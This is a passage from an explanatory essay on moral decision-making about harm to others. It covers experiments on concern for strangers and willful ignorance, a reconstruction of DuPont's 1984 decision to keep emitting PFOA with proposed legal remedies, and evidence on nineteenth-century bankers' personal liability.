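The number of people affected does matter in some other settings. In *Is human life worth peanuts?*, participants answered hypothetical questions about plans to save lives, and they took fewer risks when 600 lives were at stake than when six were. However, they were choosing how much risk to take with a group's lives, not weighing the group against a benefit to somebody else. People may also be more likely to consider how many are affected when the harm is death than when it is a small loss of money.

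### Paying to spare a stranger pain

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, found much more concern for others. They formed 80 anonymous pairs, each with a decider and a receiver, and adjusted the electric shocks to each person's pain threshold. The decider sat alone at a computer and made about 150 choices, such as seven shocks for £10 or ten shocks for £15. The shocks would go to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half. The decider always kept the money. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

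According to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, deciders gave up an average of 20p to prevent each shock to themselves and 40p to prevent each shock to the stranger. They wanted 30p for each added shock to themselves and 50p for each added shock to the stranger. They therefore weighted the stranger's pain 1.7 to 2 times as heavily as their own. The concern weight in the earlier model cannot go above 1, so that model cannot represent these deciders' choices.

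Embarrassment is an unlikely explanation, because the deciders knew that their choices would stay secret. They also hesitated longer over shocks to strangers, and the longer they took, the more often they chose the kinder option, according to Fradera's *A shocking result* (2014). But their concern about causing a stranger pain did not make them generally willing to part with money, since the same volunteers gave only about 20% of their winnings to charity when they had the chance.

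Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, repeated the comparison with 63 participants and added a case in which participants could take shocks to earn money for a stranger. Participants again accepted fewer offers when a stranger would suffer for their profit than when they would suffer for it themselves. The effect was about 0.40, measured as the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants. But they were far more reluctant to suffer for a stranger's profit than for their own, with an effect of about 0.97. Participants who were more reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain were not reliably more willing to suffer for a stranger's profit.

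People's tendency to protect strangers more than themselves also depends on whether they are making a gain or avoiding a loss. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, gave 80 deciders 240 choices each. In half of the choices, accepting more shocks brought in more money, and in the other half it reduced a loss. The deciders protected strangers more than themselves when they stood to gain money, with an effect of about 0.43 on their estimated aversion to causing shocks. When they were reducing a loss, the effect was about 0.09 and could easily have been chance. Managers of a company that already sells a harmful product may see a recall as a loss to avoid, the situation in which the deciders showed no clear extra concern for strangers.

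Unlike the Munich games, the shock experiments involve pain instead of money and one victim instead of many. *The emergence of hyper-altruistic behaviour in conflictual situations* leaves open whether people would show the same extra concern when their choice could harm several people. If people judge a group by a typical member, their concern might be strong for the first victim but grow very little with each additional one.

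### Taking risks on someone else's behalf

In both kinds of experiment, the decider knew exactly what the other person would lose or suffer, whereas insiders usually impose a chance of harm. In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) tested whether people become reckless when a gamble's outcome falls on somebody else. They combined 49 studies, with 7,576 participants in total, that compared the risks people took for themselves with those they took on behalf of others.

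Overall there was no difference. The average effect was 0.009 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.092 to 0.109, where a positive number means taking more risk for others. The averages did vary by subject:

| Kind of decision | Average effect | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships, such as whether to approach a possible partner | 0.57 | More risk for others |
| Medical treatment | −0.30 | Less risk for others |
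| Money | 0.04 | No clear difference |

The medical result fits Bovens's suggestion that a good doctor may be more cautious with a patient's life than with her own. The evidence about money is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because nearly all of them used small sums. People took less risk for others than for themselves when every outcome was a loss, and perhaps slightly more when every outcome was a gain. The difference may also depend on how people learn about a risk. *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that people chose more cautiously for others after learning the odds through experience, but not after reading a description of them.

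In these studies the other person received the gain as well as the loss, so the decider had nothing to gain by putting that person at risk. In the terms of the earlier model, both the decider's benefit and the return share were zero. The meta-analysis therefore shows that insulation alone does not generally make people reckless, but it provides little evidence about people who are insulated and also stand to gain.

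Some evidence suggests that having to answer for a choice makes people more careful. Batteux and colleagues cite an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk with other people's money than with their own until the researchers made them accountable. They also cite research finding that doctors chose more conservatively for patients because they feared legal consequences. Both findings are what one would expect from a higher return share, but too few studies varied accountability for the meta-analysis to test its effect.

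### Choosing not to know

A decision-maker who cares about others can keep the perceived probability, q, low by avoiding information about the harm her choices may do, which is called willful ignorance.

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports an experiment in which people could avoid learning how their choice affected someone else. In the basic game, the decider could take $6 and leave another person $1, or take $5 and leave the other person $5. About three quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, a coin flip had already determined whether the other person's payoffs stayed the same or were swapped, so taking $6 might leave the other person $5. The decider could click a button to find out for free, but nearly half did not. When the payoffs were the original ones, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split.

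If a decider hasn't clicked the button, the other person's expected payoff is $3 whichever option the decider picks. Taking the $6 then seems to do no harm on average, so a decider who cares about others can take it without feeling guilty. If she did anything wrong, it was deciding earlier not to click.

A purely selfish person also has no reason to click to learn how a choice affects someone else, so ignorance does not prove that a person was looking for an excuse. *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues of more than 6,000 participants, found that about 40% avoided the information. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when they received it automatically. Selfish people who didn't bother to click would have chosen selfishly anyway, so the drop shows that some people who would have been generous if told took the chance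 not to find out.

A company can also avoid learning about a hazard by not commissioning a study, as DuPont did when it chose not to look further into the hazards of the chemical PFOA. It may also have a legal motive that the participants lacked, because a study that finds a hazard increases its expected liability if a court will consider what it knew. Heavier penalties for knowingly causing harm could therefore make ignorance more attractive. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company is liable whether or not it knew about the hazard.

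### Judging what one likes to be safe

People can also underestimate a risk without avoiding information. Under the affect heuristic, they judge an activity's risks and benefits by their overall feeling about it. If they like it, they tend to see large benefits and small risks.

In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic reported that people who rated a technology as more beneficial tended to rate it as less risky. One would expect the opposite, or no relation, since people have little reason to tolerate an activity that is both dangerous and useless. In 2000 Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested whether feelings about a technology explain this pattern, in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. Time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, strengthened the inverse relation. In a second experiment, participants read only about the benefits or only about the risks of technologies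 such as nuclear power. Learning that the benefits were high tended to lower the perceived risk, although these participants had read nothing about risk. Efendić and colleagues later repeated the second experiment with a much larger sample and broadly confirmed its results.

For an insider, this means b and q may not be independent, because if a large benefit makes the insider like the project, it may also lower the perceived chance of harm. The insider with s = 0.2 in the first section would no longer refuse if enthusiasm lowered q from 1% to just over 0.8%.

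That step goes beyond the experiments. The participants used scales to rate technologies they had no money invested in, so the results do not show how much having a bonus or career at stake would change an expert's estimate. Feeling may also influence experts less than laypeople when accident data are available. It can have more influence when an event has never happened and the estimate depends on judgment.

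### From students to executives

The Munich students faced different conditions from executives. They were anonymous, had only a few euros and no reputation at stake, and did not meet or discuss their choices with anyone. Each was also as likely as anyone else to end up as a payer, whereas a factory's owners may never live beside one. A company can hire analysts to add up the harm, and its lawyers will warn it about lawsuits. But executives also face pressures that the students did not, such as sales targets and a duty to shareholders, which can make ignoring outsiders feel like part of the job.

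The games can show that a tendency to shift costs to other people exists without those pressures. The deciders in the second set of games had no bonus, no boss and nothing to gain, and they still made forty people pay to help one. Greed therefore cannot explain every such decision. The experiments cannot give a value of w for a chemical company, and they should not be used to predict how often executives will approve a dangerous project.

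Executives sometimes behave better than students. In a 2004 study by Fehr and List, Costa Rican chief executives and students played a game in which one person entrusts money to another, and the executives trusted more and returned more. But each player in that game has only one partner, and the Munich results suggest that treating one person decently is weak evidence of how someone will treat a large group.

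Doctors provide a closer test, because insurance spreads the cost of their decisions over many people. Schumacher and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which McKinlay, Potter and Feldman showed doctors videotapes of patients with chest pain. The doctors were more likely to diagnose a heart problem in insured older patients than in uninsured ones, and that diagnosis leads to more expensive care. Records of real treatment show a similar pattern. Privately insured mothers in the United States have more cesareans than uninsured mothers, and doctors in Switzerland are less likely to replace a brand-name drug with a cheaper generic when the patient pays little of the difference.

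These findings could mean that doctors care about the patient in front of them and give little thought to everyone who pays premiums. They could also mean that doctors earn more from insured patients, or know that uninsured patients can't afford the treatment. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to hold the doctor's pay and the patient's bill constant and vary only the number of people who share the cost, as the Munich experiment did with students.

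## DuPont and PFOA, 1984: a decision reconstructed from company files

Researchers can rarely watch executives weigh profits against harm to strangers, but lawsuits forced the chemical company DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents about perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which the company called C-8. DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia from 1951 to 2013. The chemical does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, and the chemical had reached the drinking water of about 70,000 people. In 2012 an independent panel of scientists linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

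In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Shapira and Zingales use these documents to reconstruct DuPont's 1984 decision to keep using PFOA without paying to reduce emissions. They conclude that this was probably the most profitable choice, although it was clearly bad for society. Their result holds under a fairly wide range of assumptions, but the documents don't show that anyone at DuPont made this calculation.

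### What DuPont knew

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noticed high liver enzymes in workers' blood, and in 1979 the company's laboratory reported that the chemical had killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that the human body gets rid of PFOA very slowly.

3M, which supplied the PFOA, told DuPont in 1981 that the fetuses of exposed rats had developed eye defects. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant workers and found the chemical in umbilical cord blood. Two of the seven babies had eye and nostril defects. Seven births are too few to establish a cause, but the 29% rate was above the 20% that DuPont considered alarming under its own guidelines.

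Later evidence was more reassuring. McKusick (1982), in *Meeting with 3M on C-8 (FC-143)*, reported that 3M had described two further studies, one in rats and one in rabbits, that found no birth defects. In October 1983, a DuPont employee wrote in *C-8 Environmental Status* that there were no known medical problems from exposure, but that colleagues were concerned about air emissions because the chemical accumulated in blood.

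In 1984 DuPont sent employees to collect tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant, without telling the public why. They found PFOA in the water of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio. Shapira and Zingales say this discovery prompted a meeting at company headquarters in May. The timing is less clear in the meeting memo, *C-8 Meeting Summary* (1984), where Schmid dated the water results to May 21, the day before the meeting, and suggested reviewing the plant's position in light of them. Some of those present may have known little about the contamination.

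### Workers and neighbors

DuPont had been much more careful with its workers than with the people outside the plant. In 1978 it told staff that 3M had found elevated fluorine in the blood of exposed workers. It then began testing its workers' blood, installed engineering controls and supplied protective equipment. After the 1981 rat study, it promptly reassigned all women who might be exposed. By 1982 it had a final limit for workers of 10 micrograms of PFOA per cubic meter of air. The chart of exposure limits that Schmid attached to the memo lists the limit for the public as "none established".

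The neighbors could not protect themselves, because they did not know about the chemical. DuPont kept the water results from both communities and from state regulators for nearly two decades, according to the campaign group EWG (2003). The workers were outsiders too, but DuPont could expect to face more consequences for harming them, because a worker who fell ill would know where she had been exposed, while a neighbor with kidney cancer had never heard of PFOA. DuPont may also have treated the workers differently because exposure was higher inside the plant, though that does not explain why it told the neighbors nothing.

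### The three options

According to Shapira and Zingales, the managers could stop using PFOA, keep using it and pay to reduce the emissions, or continue as before. The legal and medical departments were expected to favor eliminating the emissions, while the business side worried about a very profitable product.

An incinerator for the exhaust from the Teflon dryers would cost $1m to build and $1m a year to run, or about 15 cents per pound of product. Washing the PFOA out of the exhaust would cost more but might pay for itself if DuPont could reuse what it recovered. Schmid wrote that none of the options was economically attractive for the business unit, but that the costs were small for the corporation as a whole.

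The memo contains no final decision. Schmid expected DuPont to eliminate its emissions eventually, by some method that would not penalize the business. Instead, the company carried on without the incinerator and expanded production. The plant's emissions rose from an estimated 37,000 pounds in 1984 to 86,806 pounds in 1999, according to EWG.

### What each option was worth

To compare the options, Shapira and Zingales convert every sum into its value in 1984. They use several discount rates, because some sums are riskier than others and some already exclude inflation.

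| Item | Annual discount rate | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits that depended on PFOA | 17.1%, with profits growing by 4.2% | $760m to $1.5bn |
| Harm to the neighbors' health | 5.6% | $369m |
| Building and running the incinerator | 5.6% | $18.8m |
| DuPont's later legal payments | 9.8% | About $100m |

Shapira and Zingales base their discount rates on the 9.8% interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. For sums already expressed in 1984 prices, they subtract expected inflation of 4.2% to get 5.6%. For the profits, they add 8% for business risk to the original 9.8%, which gives 17.8%, though they mistakenly state 17.1%. Using the higher rate would lower the profits by only about 5%.

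The appendix adds to the confusion by citing a ten-year Treasury rate of 13.5% for the health costs. That would be 9.3% after inflation, but the main text gives 5.6%. If the health costs fell evenly over the thirty years to 2013, using 9.3% instead of 5.6% would reduce the $369m to about $260m. The incinerator figure clearly uses 5.6% and assumes that the incinerator would run forever. If its costs ended in 2013, the figure would be closer to $15m.

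Shapira and Zingales calculate the health costs of only the six diseases, and only among the 70,000 people in the most exposed water districts. They estimate, for example, 21 extra cases of kidney cancer and 140 of thyroid disease each year. They then add up medical bills and lost lives, valuing each life at $3.6m in 1984 prices. They leave out environmental damage and call the result ultraconservative.

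The estimate of 140 extra cases of thyroid disease a year may not be so cautious. It implies about 4,200 extra cases over thirty years, but by 2012 only 3,500 people in the area had a diagnosis of any of the six diseases. Some patients will have died or moved away, but the gap is large. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the harm would still be nearly double the cost of the incinerator.

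An impartial decision-maker using these figures would have kept making Teflon, because the profits alone exceeded the estimated harm, but would have cut the emissions. The case is easier to judge than most pollution disputes because protecting the neighbors did not require giving up a valuable product.

### How $1bn became $100m

At 9.8% a year, money grows about 22-fold in 33 years, so a company that set aside $46m in 1984 could pay a $1bn penalty in 2017. Shapira and Zingales calculate that DuPont would have had to set aside about $100m, because it paid a good part of the total before 2017. They list $107m paid in 2005 for a class action by residents, plus about $350m for a health study and medical monitoring. The same year DuPont paid the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $16.5m for withholding information. These 2005 sums were worth about $66m in 1984. The $670m that DuPont paid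 in 2017 to settle 3,500 personal claims adds only $31m to the 1984 value.

Delay helps the company when it pays long after the harm occurs. If DuPont had compensated people as they fell ill, discounting would have reduced the present value of the harm and the payments alike.

Leaving out the incinerator was profitable for DuPont if

**C > π(L + R)**

where

- C is the cost of the incinerator;
- π is the chance, as managers saw it, that DuPont would be caught and punished;
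- L is the value in 1984 of the legal payments;
- R is the value in 1984 of any loss of reputation.

With C at $18.8m, L at $100m and R at zero, polluting pays if π is below 19%. Stopping production would have been far from profitable because, even if punishment were certain, it would have cost $100m, against profits of at least $760m.

DuPont's return share (s in the first section's model) would have been about 27% ($100m of $369m) if punishment were certain. At a 19% chance of punishment, it would have been about 5%.

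The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Polluting pays if the chance of punishment is below |
|---|---|
| As in the article | 19% |
| The incinerator would have prevented only half of the payments | 38% |
| A single payment of $1bn in 2017 | 41% |
| The ten-year rate of 13.5% for both costs and payments | 27% |
| A loss of reputation as large as the legal payments | 9% |

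The second row may be the most realistic. The incinerator would have treated only emissions to the air, which Schmid put at 16,000 of the 37,000 pounds leaving the plant each year. DuPont had a separate plan to cut its discharges to the river by switching to another chemical. Schmid also noted that the company was already liable for 32 years of past operation, which an incinerator could not change. Both points make polluting look more profitable than Shapira and Zingales claim. Only the last row weakens their case. They argue that DuPont's reputation suffered little, but a cautious manager in 1984 could not have counted on that.

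### Would 19% have seemed high?

Shapira and Zingales cannot establish how likely the executives thought they were to be caught, so they look for indirect evidence. In 1991 the EPA let chemical companies report risks late without the full penalty. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies had evidently been withholding a lot of information without being caught.

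They also point to four unlikely events that helped the victims:

- A family whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill found Robert Bilott, a corporate defense lawyer, through a family connection. He knew the chemical industry and had a salary from a large firm, so he could afford to pursue the case for almost twenty years.
- DuPont's lawyers had written frank emails about PFOA without realizing that the other side could obtain them.
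- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team spent $70m from the class action on a health study instead of simply sharing it out. It offered residents $400 each to take part, and about 65,000 did.

If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, all four would happen about 6% of the time. But this is the probability of only one route to punishment, and there may have been others. Another farmer could have sued, or a 3M employee could have gone to the authorities, as one later did. Some of the four events also had more effect on how much DuPont paid than on whether it was caught. Without the health study, for example, it would still have paid something. The large number of reports in 1991 is better evidence that the chance of being caught seemed low.

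### Was it a deliberate calculation?

Shapira and Zingales show that polluting could have been profitable, but the memo offers mixed support for the claim that managers polluted because they had worked this out. The participants agreed that the deciding issues were "corporate image, and corporate liability", so they were clearly thinking about what the harm might cost DuPont. However, Schmid also recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, and his charts state that PFOA did not cause cancer or birth defects.

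That consensus may have been sincere. If so, the managers thought the probability of harm, q, was low and saw no large harm to weigh against profits. However, the charts mention the 3M rat study and the later negative studies but not the seven babies of DuPont's own workers. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents do not clearly show a conscious decision to harm anyone. They put more weight on how DuPont settled its doubts, by continuing to use the chemical and not paying for more research. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study PFOA further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

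There is also some doubt about how large a penalty the managers expected. Shapira and Zingales cite a description of PFOA as DuPont's "number one legal issue", but they date it to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the description is weak evidence of what managers expected in 1984.

Schmid's remark about costs suggests another explanation. The business unit would have paid for the incinerator, while the whole corporation would have paid for a lawsuit, probably under different managers. The unit could therefore gain by passing a risk to DuPont's own shareholders. On this reading, the people who made the decision had a much lower return share than the company, so the decision need not have been good for shareholders.

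### Why three checks failed together

Lawsuits, regulators and the fear of a bad reputation are all supposed to stop companies from harming outsiders. In this case they couldn't be relied on to back each other up, because all three depended on the same information, and DuPont and 3M had nearly all of it for decades.

People cannot sue over a chemical they have never heard of, and DuPont took care to keep the public from learning about PFOA. A company lawyer held workshops on what not to write down about it. In 1994, executives received a memo on its effects in numbered copies that they had to return for shredding. Information about PFOA began to come out in the early 2000s, but DuPont did not pay the largest settlement until about sixteen years later.

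The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempted chemicals already in use unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. In practice that evidence had to come from the manufacturer, which would lose money by supplying it. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the evidence harder to put together. Years after the meeting, it adopted a guideline of 1 part per billion for drinking water. When tests near the plant found more than that, it raised the guideline to 150. Later, a West Virginia official who had signed an agreement with DuPont went to work for the consultants DuPont hired to carry it out. Shapira and Zingales note that the prospect of an industry job can make some regulators work harder, to impress future employers. But a regulator who is a chemist in a town with one large chemical company has less reason to be tough on it.

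**Reputation.** By the time the national press took up the story in 2003, 19 of the 29 people whom Shapira and Zingales identify as DuPont directors in 1984 had died or retired. The press named none of the business executives involved, and among senior staff it named only the former medical director. Local newspapers depended on DuPont's advertising, and the farmers who sued were shunned at church. Chad Holliday, DuPont's chief executive for most of the 2000s, later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell, which praised his record on sustainability.

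Once Bilott had the documents, the three checks began to reinforce one another. He sent evidence to the EPA, journalists quoted court papers, which they could do safe from libel claims, and the publicity brought new plaintiffs.

### Liability for PFAS since the settlement

PFOA belongs to a family of more than 12,000 chemicals called PFAS. The EPA has lowered its limit for PFOA to 4 parts per trillion, 250 times stricter than DuPont's first guideline. In 2024 it also listed PFOA as a hazardous substance under the federal cleanup law, which allows new lawsuits over cleanup costs. Plaintiffs have used evidence from the DuPont cases to sue 3M and other companies, and in May 2025 3M announced it had resolved New Jersey's claims over PFAS.

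It is harder to say how much DuPont's own decision will finally cost, or who will pay. DuPont moved its PFOA business into a new company, Chemours, shortly before losing the first of the personal injury trials in 2015. The judge warned that the move would not necessarily protect DuPont from liability, but DuPont has since referred questions from the press to Chemours.

Shapira and Zingales think future payments are unlikely to change their conclusion, and they are right for moderate sums. Another $1bn paid in 2026 would have been worth $20m in 1984, which lowers the threshold from 19% to about 16%. A further $10bn would lower it to about 6%, roughly the chance in their four-event example. In that case, a manager who foresaw everything might have bought the incinerator if it would have prevented most of those costs.

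### Remedies that bring information out

Larger fines are one remedy. If the chance of punishment was 6%, payments three times as large would have made the incinerator worthwhile. But larger fines also make concealment more valuable. If hiding evidence cuts the chance of punishment from 20% to 10%, it is worth $10m to a company facing a $100m penalty, and $100m if the penalty is $1bn. Fines are also limited by what the company can pay. Shapira and Zingales therefore concentrate on getting information out sooner.

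Shapira and Zingales want the law to reward employees who expose pollution, because DuPont employees who knew about PFOA had strong reasons to keep quiet. One recalled that he "wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family". The proposal is modeled on the US False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue someone who has defrauded the government (a qui tam suit) and keep at least 15% of what the government recovers. A similar law for pollution would let employees bring the case directly where regulators are slow or too close to the industry. A federal program that began in 2024 pays for tips about other corporate crimes but does not cover pollution.

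They believe that a reward of tens of millions would have persuaded somebody at DuPont to speak. The size of the reward would depend on which payments it was based on. Fifteen percent of the EPA's $16.5m penalty is about $2.5m, which might not make up for a lost career in a town with one main employer. A share of the compensation would be much larger, but it would have to come from the victims or from an extra charge on the company. An employee might also gain by waiting until the penalty had grown, so the law would need to reward early reports.

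**Directors' duty of oversight.** Delaware law requires directors to set up a system for monitoring whether the company obeys the law, and to respond to that system's warnings. Judges used to dismiss nearly all lawsuits over this duty but have become more willing to hear them. In a case about the Boeing 737 Max, shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents. Courts can now treat missing records as evidence against directors when the risk is central to the business. Even Bilott came to think that DuPont's chief executive had not known the worst about PFOA at the time. If ignorance is no longer a defense, directors have a reason to ask about such dangers.

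The duty concerns only compliance with the law, however, and much of the pollution may have been legal in 1984. DuPont's clearest offense was failing to report what it knew. Directors may also have left by the time shareholders learn of the problem, as most of DuPont's had. In 2025 Delaware restricted shareholders' access to company documents, which makes such cases harder to bring.

**Interest on late compensation.** Prejudgment interest is interest on compensation from when a claim arises until the court's judgment. At a high enough rate, a company gains nothing by dragging out a case. Many courts award simple interest, which is paid only on the original sum. Over 33 years at 9.8%, a debt grows to about four times its original size with simple interest and 22 times with compound interest. Shapira and Zingales propose compound interest at the company's borrowing rate and looser conditions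 for awarding it.

By their estimate, paying ten years sooner would have raised the 1984 value of the sanctions from $100m to $255m and cut the threshold to 7.4%. For twenty years, they give $746m and 2.5%, though at 9.8% a year the figures would be about $650m and 2.9%. Either way the effect is large, but interest normally starts when a claim arises, so someone who developed cancer in 2005 would receive none for the years between 1984 and then. Interest also doesn't help anyone who never learns what made them ill.

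**A tax on secret settlements.** A company can avoid other claims by paying one victim extra to keep quiet. Shapira and Zingales propose taxing settlements that include a secrecy clause, with exemptions for genuine privacy. Defenders of secrecy reply that the company is still deterred, because a shrewd victim can demand the full value of all the lawsuits it avoids. But a family with dead cattle cannot know that thousands of people have a claim. The tax rate would also be hard to set. If silence saves a company $50m, a 20% tax on a $5m settlement costs it only $1m, which is too little to make it give up secrecy. Requiring evidence of danger to be shared with regulators would be more direct, although earlier attempts to make lawyers report wrongdoing have largely failed.

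Courts can also order a company to pay for research, as the West Virginia settlement in effect did. Others can then study a chemical even if the company refuses to. A judge can also tell the jury to assume that destroyed evidence was unfavorable to the company. The judge in the DuPont case was prepared to do this after the company's leading PFOA toxicologist destroyed his notes.

These remedies mostly work after people have been exposed, which is late for a chemical that never breaks down. Shapira and Zingales therefore suggest reversing the burden of proof for persistent chemicals. Companies would have to show such a chemical was safe before selling it, and stop production if they learned later that it was persistent. Chemicals that break down could stay on the market until someone showed they were harmful. Europe is already more cautious than the United States, but its regulators still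 need substantial evidence to classify a chemical as persistent, and industry lobbying has held back wider restrictions.

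## Bankers with and without personal liability

By the time DuPont paid for its pollution, most of its 1984 directors had died or retired, and the company's shareholders bore the cost. American bankers in the nineteenth century bore more of the losses from their decisions themselves. When a bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment plus an equal amount of their personal property, and the bank's president was usually one of the largest shareholders. Between 1844 and 1862, new marriage laws in New England happened to reduce this risk for some bankers but not others, so researchers can test whether personal liability makes people more careful.

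### Why a bank's owner might take a losing bet

Limited liability matters more in banking than in most industries because banks work mainly with borrowed money. Suppose an owner puts $10m into a bank and takes in $90m of interest-free deposits. The owner can make safe loans or take a gamble that succeeds half the time.

| | Safe loans | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
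| The bank ends up with | $102m | $120m | $70m | $95m |
| Depositors get back | $90m | $90m | $70m | $80m |
| The owner keeps | $12m | $30m | $0 | $15m |

The gamble turns $100m into $95m on average, but the owner still prefers it. It raises the owner's expected payoff from $12m to $15m, because depositors bear the last $20m of the loss if it fails.

Suppose the law imposes double liability, so the owner must pay depositors up to another $10m after a failure. The gamble is then worth only $10m to him on average, and safe loans are better. But his choice depends on how much property the depositors can reach. Say his household has $10m outside the bank, $4m of it his and $6m his wife's. If depositors can take all of it, he refuses the gamble, but if they can take only his $4m, the gamble is worth $13m to him and he goes ahead. In the first section's model, his return share is 0.5 in the first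 case and 0.2 in the second, and his choice changes at 0.3.

More capital would also stop the owner, because he would have too much to lose if he had to put in at least $16m of the $100m himself. Depositors who knew about the gamble would stop him too. They would demand $110m back when it succeeded to make up for their losses when it failed, and the owner could then expect only $5m. The gamble therefore depends on depositors who don't notice the risk, or who don't mind it because a government insures them.

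### The wedding date as a comparison

Under the old common law, a wife's movable property became her husband's when they married. His creditors could take it, along with the income from her land. The new Married Women's Property Acts protected her property from them, but only for couples who married afterwards. A Connecticut banker who married in May 1849 risked his wife's fortune as well as his own, while one who married that July risked only his own.

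Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to study national banks in New England from 1867 to 1880. Using marriage records and the census, they traced 546 of the 687 men who were bank presidents between 1867 and 1873. About a quarter of those traced had married after a new law, and these are the "protected" bankers. The numbers here are from the 2018 working paper of the same title.

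The setting lacks several complications of modern banking. Presidents received a flat salary and no bonuses. Deposits were uninsured and the banks were too small to expect a rescue, so depositors had strong reason to monitor them. The federal regulator also made a serious effort to collect from shareholders of failed banks, although it recovered only 41% of the $6.8m it demanded in the 1870s.

A wedding date is useful because most of these men married decades before the study period, for reasons that presumably had little to do with bank lending in 1870. The states also passed their laws at different times, so a man who married in 1850 was protected in Rhode Island, where the law dated from 1844, but not in Massachusetts, where it passed in 1855. Koudijs and colleagues could therefore compare bankers of about the same age who had first married at about the same age and worked in the same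 county in the same year.

Age could bias the comparison, because protected bankers were ten years younger on average (51 against 61 in 1870) and younger men may take more risks. Controlling for age shrinks the estimated effect on the banks' borrowing, but most of it remains. Risk-takers might also have delayed their weddings until a law had passed. In that case, weddings should cluster just after the new laws and the grooms should be unusually old, but the records show neither pattern.

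A harder problem is that banks that already took more risk may have chosen protected presidents. Among 142 new appointments, a bank with borrowing one standard deviation above average was 6.6 percentage points more likely to appoint a protected president. Koudijs and colleagues call this difference small and statistically insignificant, but it is not that small when only 32% of the new presidents were protected, and 142 appointments are too few to rule out that riskier banks chose protected presidents. Comparing the same bank before and after a change of president deals with the problem more directly. The effect of protection on borrowing is then about half as large and only weakly significant.

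Remarriage is another possible weakness. About 45% of the protected bankers had remarried after a first wife died, compared with 11% of the others. His wife's death was outside a banker's control, but he could choose whether to remarry and whom. Widowers who remarried may have differed from those who did not, perhaps in ways that also affected how they ran a bank.

The best evidence against all these alternatives comes from the wives' wealth, estimated from the property of families with the same surname in the 1850 census. Protected bankers borrowed more mainly when the wife's family was rich compared with her husband's. We would expect this pattern if bankers were responding to the property at stake, but it is harder to explain if protected bankers were just younger or bolder.

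### What the protected bankers did differently

The table shows the difference between banks with protected presidents and other banks. The first estimate compares banks in the same county, and the second also controls for the president's age and his age at first marriage.

| Outcome | Average bank | Difference, same county | Difference, with age controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities as a share of capital, 1867–1873 | 134% | +9.2 points | +7.8 points |
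| Share of loans written down as bad, 1870–1873 | Under 0.5% | −0.36 points | −0.46 points |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, as a share of 1873 loans | 6% | +4.1 points | +2.8 points |
| Mortgages, as a share of 1873 loans | 4% | +3.3 points | +2.0 points |
| Profit from 1873 to 1878, as a share of 1873 capital | 26% | −4.0 points | −4.9 points |
| Change in deposits, 1873–1878 | +1% | About −12% | About −13% |
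| Change in loans, 1873–1878 | −10% | About −8% | About −11% |

The first row shows leverage, the amount a bank lends and invests for each dollar of its own capital. Protected bankers raised leverage mostly by taking in more deposits.

They also put off admitting losses. Their borrowers were no more likely to be behind on payments, but the bankers wrote down fewer overdue loans and renewed more. A bank that wrote off a loan usually had to cut its dividend, so a president who waited could keep collecting dividends on his own shares. The estimates are only just statistically significant, partly because most banks wrote down nothing in a given year.

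The 2021 abstract describes some of the protected bankers' lending as fraudulent. The law barred national banks from making loans secured by real estate. It also barred them from lending any one person more than 10% of the bank's capital, unless the loan was backed by commercial paper, meaning short-term bills from actual trade. Some banks evaded the 10% limit by recording large personal loans as commercial paper, and examiners often discovered this only after a financial panic in 1873. Three banks in Providence, all with protected presidents, had lent huge sums this way to a textile company, A. & W. Sprague, which went bankrupt. Mortgages are weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because a bank could legally accept a house as extra security once an ordinary loan had gone bad.

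In Boston, Elijah Drew founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in 1872 and held about $45,000 of its shares. His second wife, whom he had married after the Massachusetts law, inherited $250,000 the following year. Drew disguised a large loan that was backed by land speculation in Texas, and paid dividends against the examiner's advice. "New notes take up old ones, and keep the debt alive," the examiner wrote in January 1877. The big borrower defaulted that month, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The regulator claimed $140,000 from Drew and recovered nothing. His wife had promised to help save his good name, but she changed her mind when she saw the size of the losses and claimed some of his remaining property as her own.

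Not every such bet failed. Edwin McNeil, a protected banker in Connecticut, broke the rules by lending mainly to one local railroad. The railroad survived the depression, and he kept collecting good dividends on more than a third of his bank's shares.

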